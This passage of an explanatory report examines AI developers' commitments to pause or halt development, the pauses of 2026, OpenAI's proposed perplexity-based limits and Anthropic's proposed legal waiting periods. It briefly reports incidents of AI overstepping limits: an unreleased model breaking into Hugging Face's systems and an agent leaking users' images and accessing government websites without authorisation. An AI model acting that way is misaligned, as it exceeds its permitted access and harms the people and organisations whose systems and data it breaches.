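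OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. During a halt, OpenAI could use this clause to lower the Critical standard and resume development sooner.

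In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations: when it has a clear lead but no strong argument that it has contained the risk, and when all its rivals can make strong safety arguments that it can't yet match. It also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's precaution that is significantly better than its own and no more costly to implement, but this doesn't require a delay.

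Outside those situations, Anthropic can pause but is not required to. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

The two companies' rules therefore differ most when a developer knows little about its rivals, which is usually the case. OpenAI would have to halt at Critical, because its exception requires confirmed evidence that a rival is less careful. Anthropic would not have to delay, because its commitments apply only when it has strong evidence about rivals.

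Google DeepMind does not require a safety case before continuing development, even at full automation, although the lack of one could delay automated research.

Probably none of these rules would require the three-month delay in the example, so the developer would have to choose to wait. Doubled progress is well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's lagging indicator, so OpenAI would have to halt only if it also had an agent that outperformed human research scientists. Doubled progress could cross Anthropic's threshold, but a delay would still depend on Anthropic's competitors.

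### Anthropic's reasons for changing its commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to stop if it couldn't build them in time.

Anthropic dropped this promise mainly because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

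For example, suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. If one stops, the total falls to about 3%. But if losing its safety research raises the other three developers' contributions to 1.33 points each, the total returns to about 4%. The argument against stopping alone therefore depends on how much rivals benefit from the careful developer's research and example, which Anthropic did not estimate.

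The marginal risk argument has a related weakness. Each of the four developers can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the other three. If all four continue for that reason, the total risk stays at 4%. The argument is also weaker for a company that leads in automated research, because its next model would add risk that no rival has yet created.

Anthropic requires its Risk Report to compare its models and precautions with those of competitors if it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

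Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close. This uncertainty left it with a weak case for joint action. It also said that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". This last reason is less relevant to research automation, for which Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4.

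Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth little if a company can withdraw it before having to stop. Some said Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They also pointed out that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on rivals' behaviour from the start. Defenders of the change answered that the policy's main purpose had always been to lead to regulation, and that early proposals for such commitments included escape clauses for this situation.

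Critics also objected to treating political will as outside the company's control, because a leading developer influences what governments consider realistic and makes a general pause less likely by calling it infeasible. In November 2026 Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. But he wanted to slow down, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

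Anthropic has the stronger argument about how much a long pause by one company could achieve, but the critics have the stronger argument about predictability. For an official planning a vaccine stockpile, a company's promise to stop at a stated point is much more useful than an assurance that it would consider stopping, even if the promised pause gains only two months.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* connects these measures with OpenAI's determination that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and with another unreleased model's break-in to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said it was not simply reacting to the breach but tightening its standards as models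 became more capable.

Besides the tighter security and monitoring described above, OpenAI introduced alignment safeguards earlier in development and devoted more computing power to studying how its systems reason and act.

This was the closest any company came to applying a halt clause. But OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still working on the update when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard for judging whether OpenAI had met the condition for continuing.

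Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to security incidents, including an agent's use of a public chatbot, which leaked users' images, and unauthorised access to government websites. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI used the pause partly to test its own defences and has since resumed frontier training.

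On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reports. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The reports don't give the number who worked on biological or cyber misuse. The main stated aims were to protect the model weights better and improve alignment.

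None of these three pauses was reported to be a response to a model crossing a research automation threshold. Anthropic's delay is the closest case, since it came twenty days after the company's declaration and was a response to the general speed of progress. The postponed model may also be one of the future models on which Anthropic based the declaration. But Amodei did not present the delay as a consequence of the crossing, and the commitments in version 3.4 probably did not require it.

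In the earlier example, the developer needs a delay of 2.7 months at METR's estimated pace. Six weeks is about half of that, and the gain is smaller if algorithms keep improving in the meantime. On the evidence so far, companies have used their pauses mainly to secure and monitor their own systems. That work protects every domain against theft and sabotage, but none has shown that it used a pause to finish safeguards for the next biological threshold.

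These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without a binding rule. OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that investors did not consider the delay ruinous. However, the company had been listed for only eleven days, and its shares may have risen for other reasons.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

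OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI would apply this limit even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold, even if this delayed progress.

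OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

Here N is the number of tokens, the short pieces into which software divides text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% probability would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

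The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores below, which OpenAI measured on its internal code. The percentages are converted on the assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
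| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's step-by-step reasoning. He expects AI to help with this safety work too, but not enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

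Unlike a research automation threshold, a perplexity limit would not require anyone to determine why models were improving. OpenAI attributes its own steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. But people testing models for biological risks have less time when models improve quickly, whatever the cause. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Cotra, of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

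However, perplexity has missed large gains, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed on a limit just below GPT-4's score, they could have made all that progress without reaching it. A company close to a future limit could likewise move its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

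O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, explains that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because they vary with the data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 200. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 200 scores 1.00. Developers could correct for tokenization by dividing by the number of characters instead, but a model trained on text similar to the passage would still have an advantage.

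A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose a model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, with 99.9% confidence every time. Its one mistake raises its log-perplexity to about 0.69. A model that gets only eight right, with 80% confidence every time, gets a better score of about 0.50. This matters more for a perplexity limit, which might fall between two similar models, than for the broad trend over many generations.

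The most serious problem for biology and cyberattack is that nobody knows which score corresponds to which danger. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI doesn't know what abilities will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for them. A limit of 0.70 might therefore stop development long before a model reaches the next biological threshold, or just after.

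The proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). O’Shei would instead base limits on which tasks a model can complete and how it behaves in isolated environments, since perplexity can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems.

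Perplexity would work better as a measure of pace within one company. thezvi argues that changes in score between models in the same family matter most at first, and measuring them requires no comparison across companies. If a company's scores began to fall twice as fast, it could slow development and run its biological and cyber tests without waiting for an agreed limit. A steady score would not justify skipping those tests, because perplexity misses some gains.

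### Anthropic's proposed speed limits

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly new model generations arrive. OpenAI's lagging indicator describes a generation every four weeks, compared with about twenty weeks in 2024. If each generation depended on help from the one before it, a 14-day wait for each generation would lengthen the cycle to six weeks and reduce the speed-up from 5 times to about 3.3 times. A 60-day wait would reduce it to about 1.6 times, and a 90-day wait to about 1.2 times. In practice, the developer could keep using its previous model while it waited, so progress would slow by less than this.

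If a generation took twenty weeks, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a tenth. The rule would therefore delay a company little when progress was slow and most when models were improving each other rapidly. A developer could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, unless the law also counted their combined effect.

Amodei also wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models past certain levels of ability if their safety and security work has not kept up, WPXI reports. This resembles OpenAI's second principle, but with legal force. He thinks voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough. The collective action problem supports his view, because a rule that binds every American developer removes much of the disadvantage of stopping first. Critics of his September proposals questioned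 whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. A long wait could indeed do more harm to a small developer that depends on a single new model than to a large one with other products to sell.

The waiting period would be most useful for biological and cyber risk if developers had to complete tests in both domains before it ended. Sixty days is long enough for several rounds on a cyber range and for automated biology tests, but too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, which took a summer. If the automated tests raised a concern that only a trial could settle, the developer would have to extend the wait or assume that the model was dangerous.
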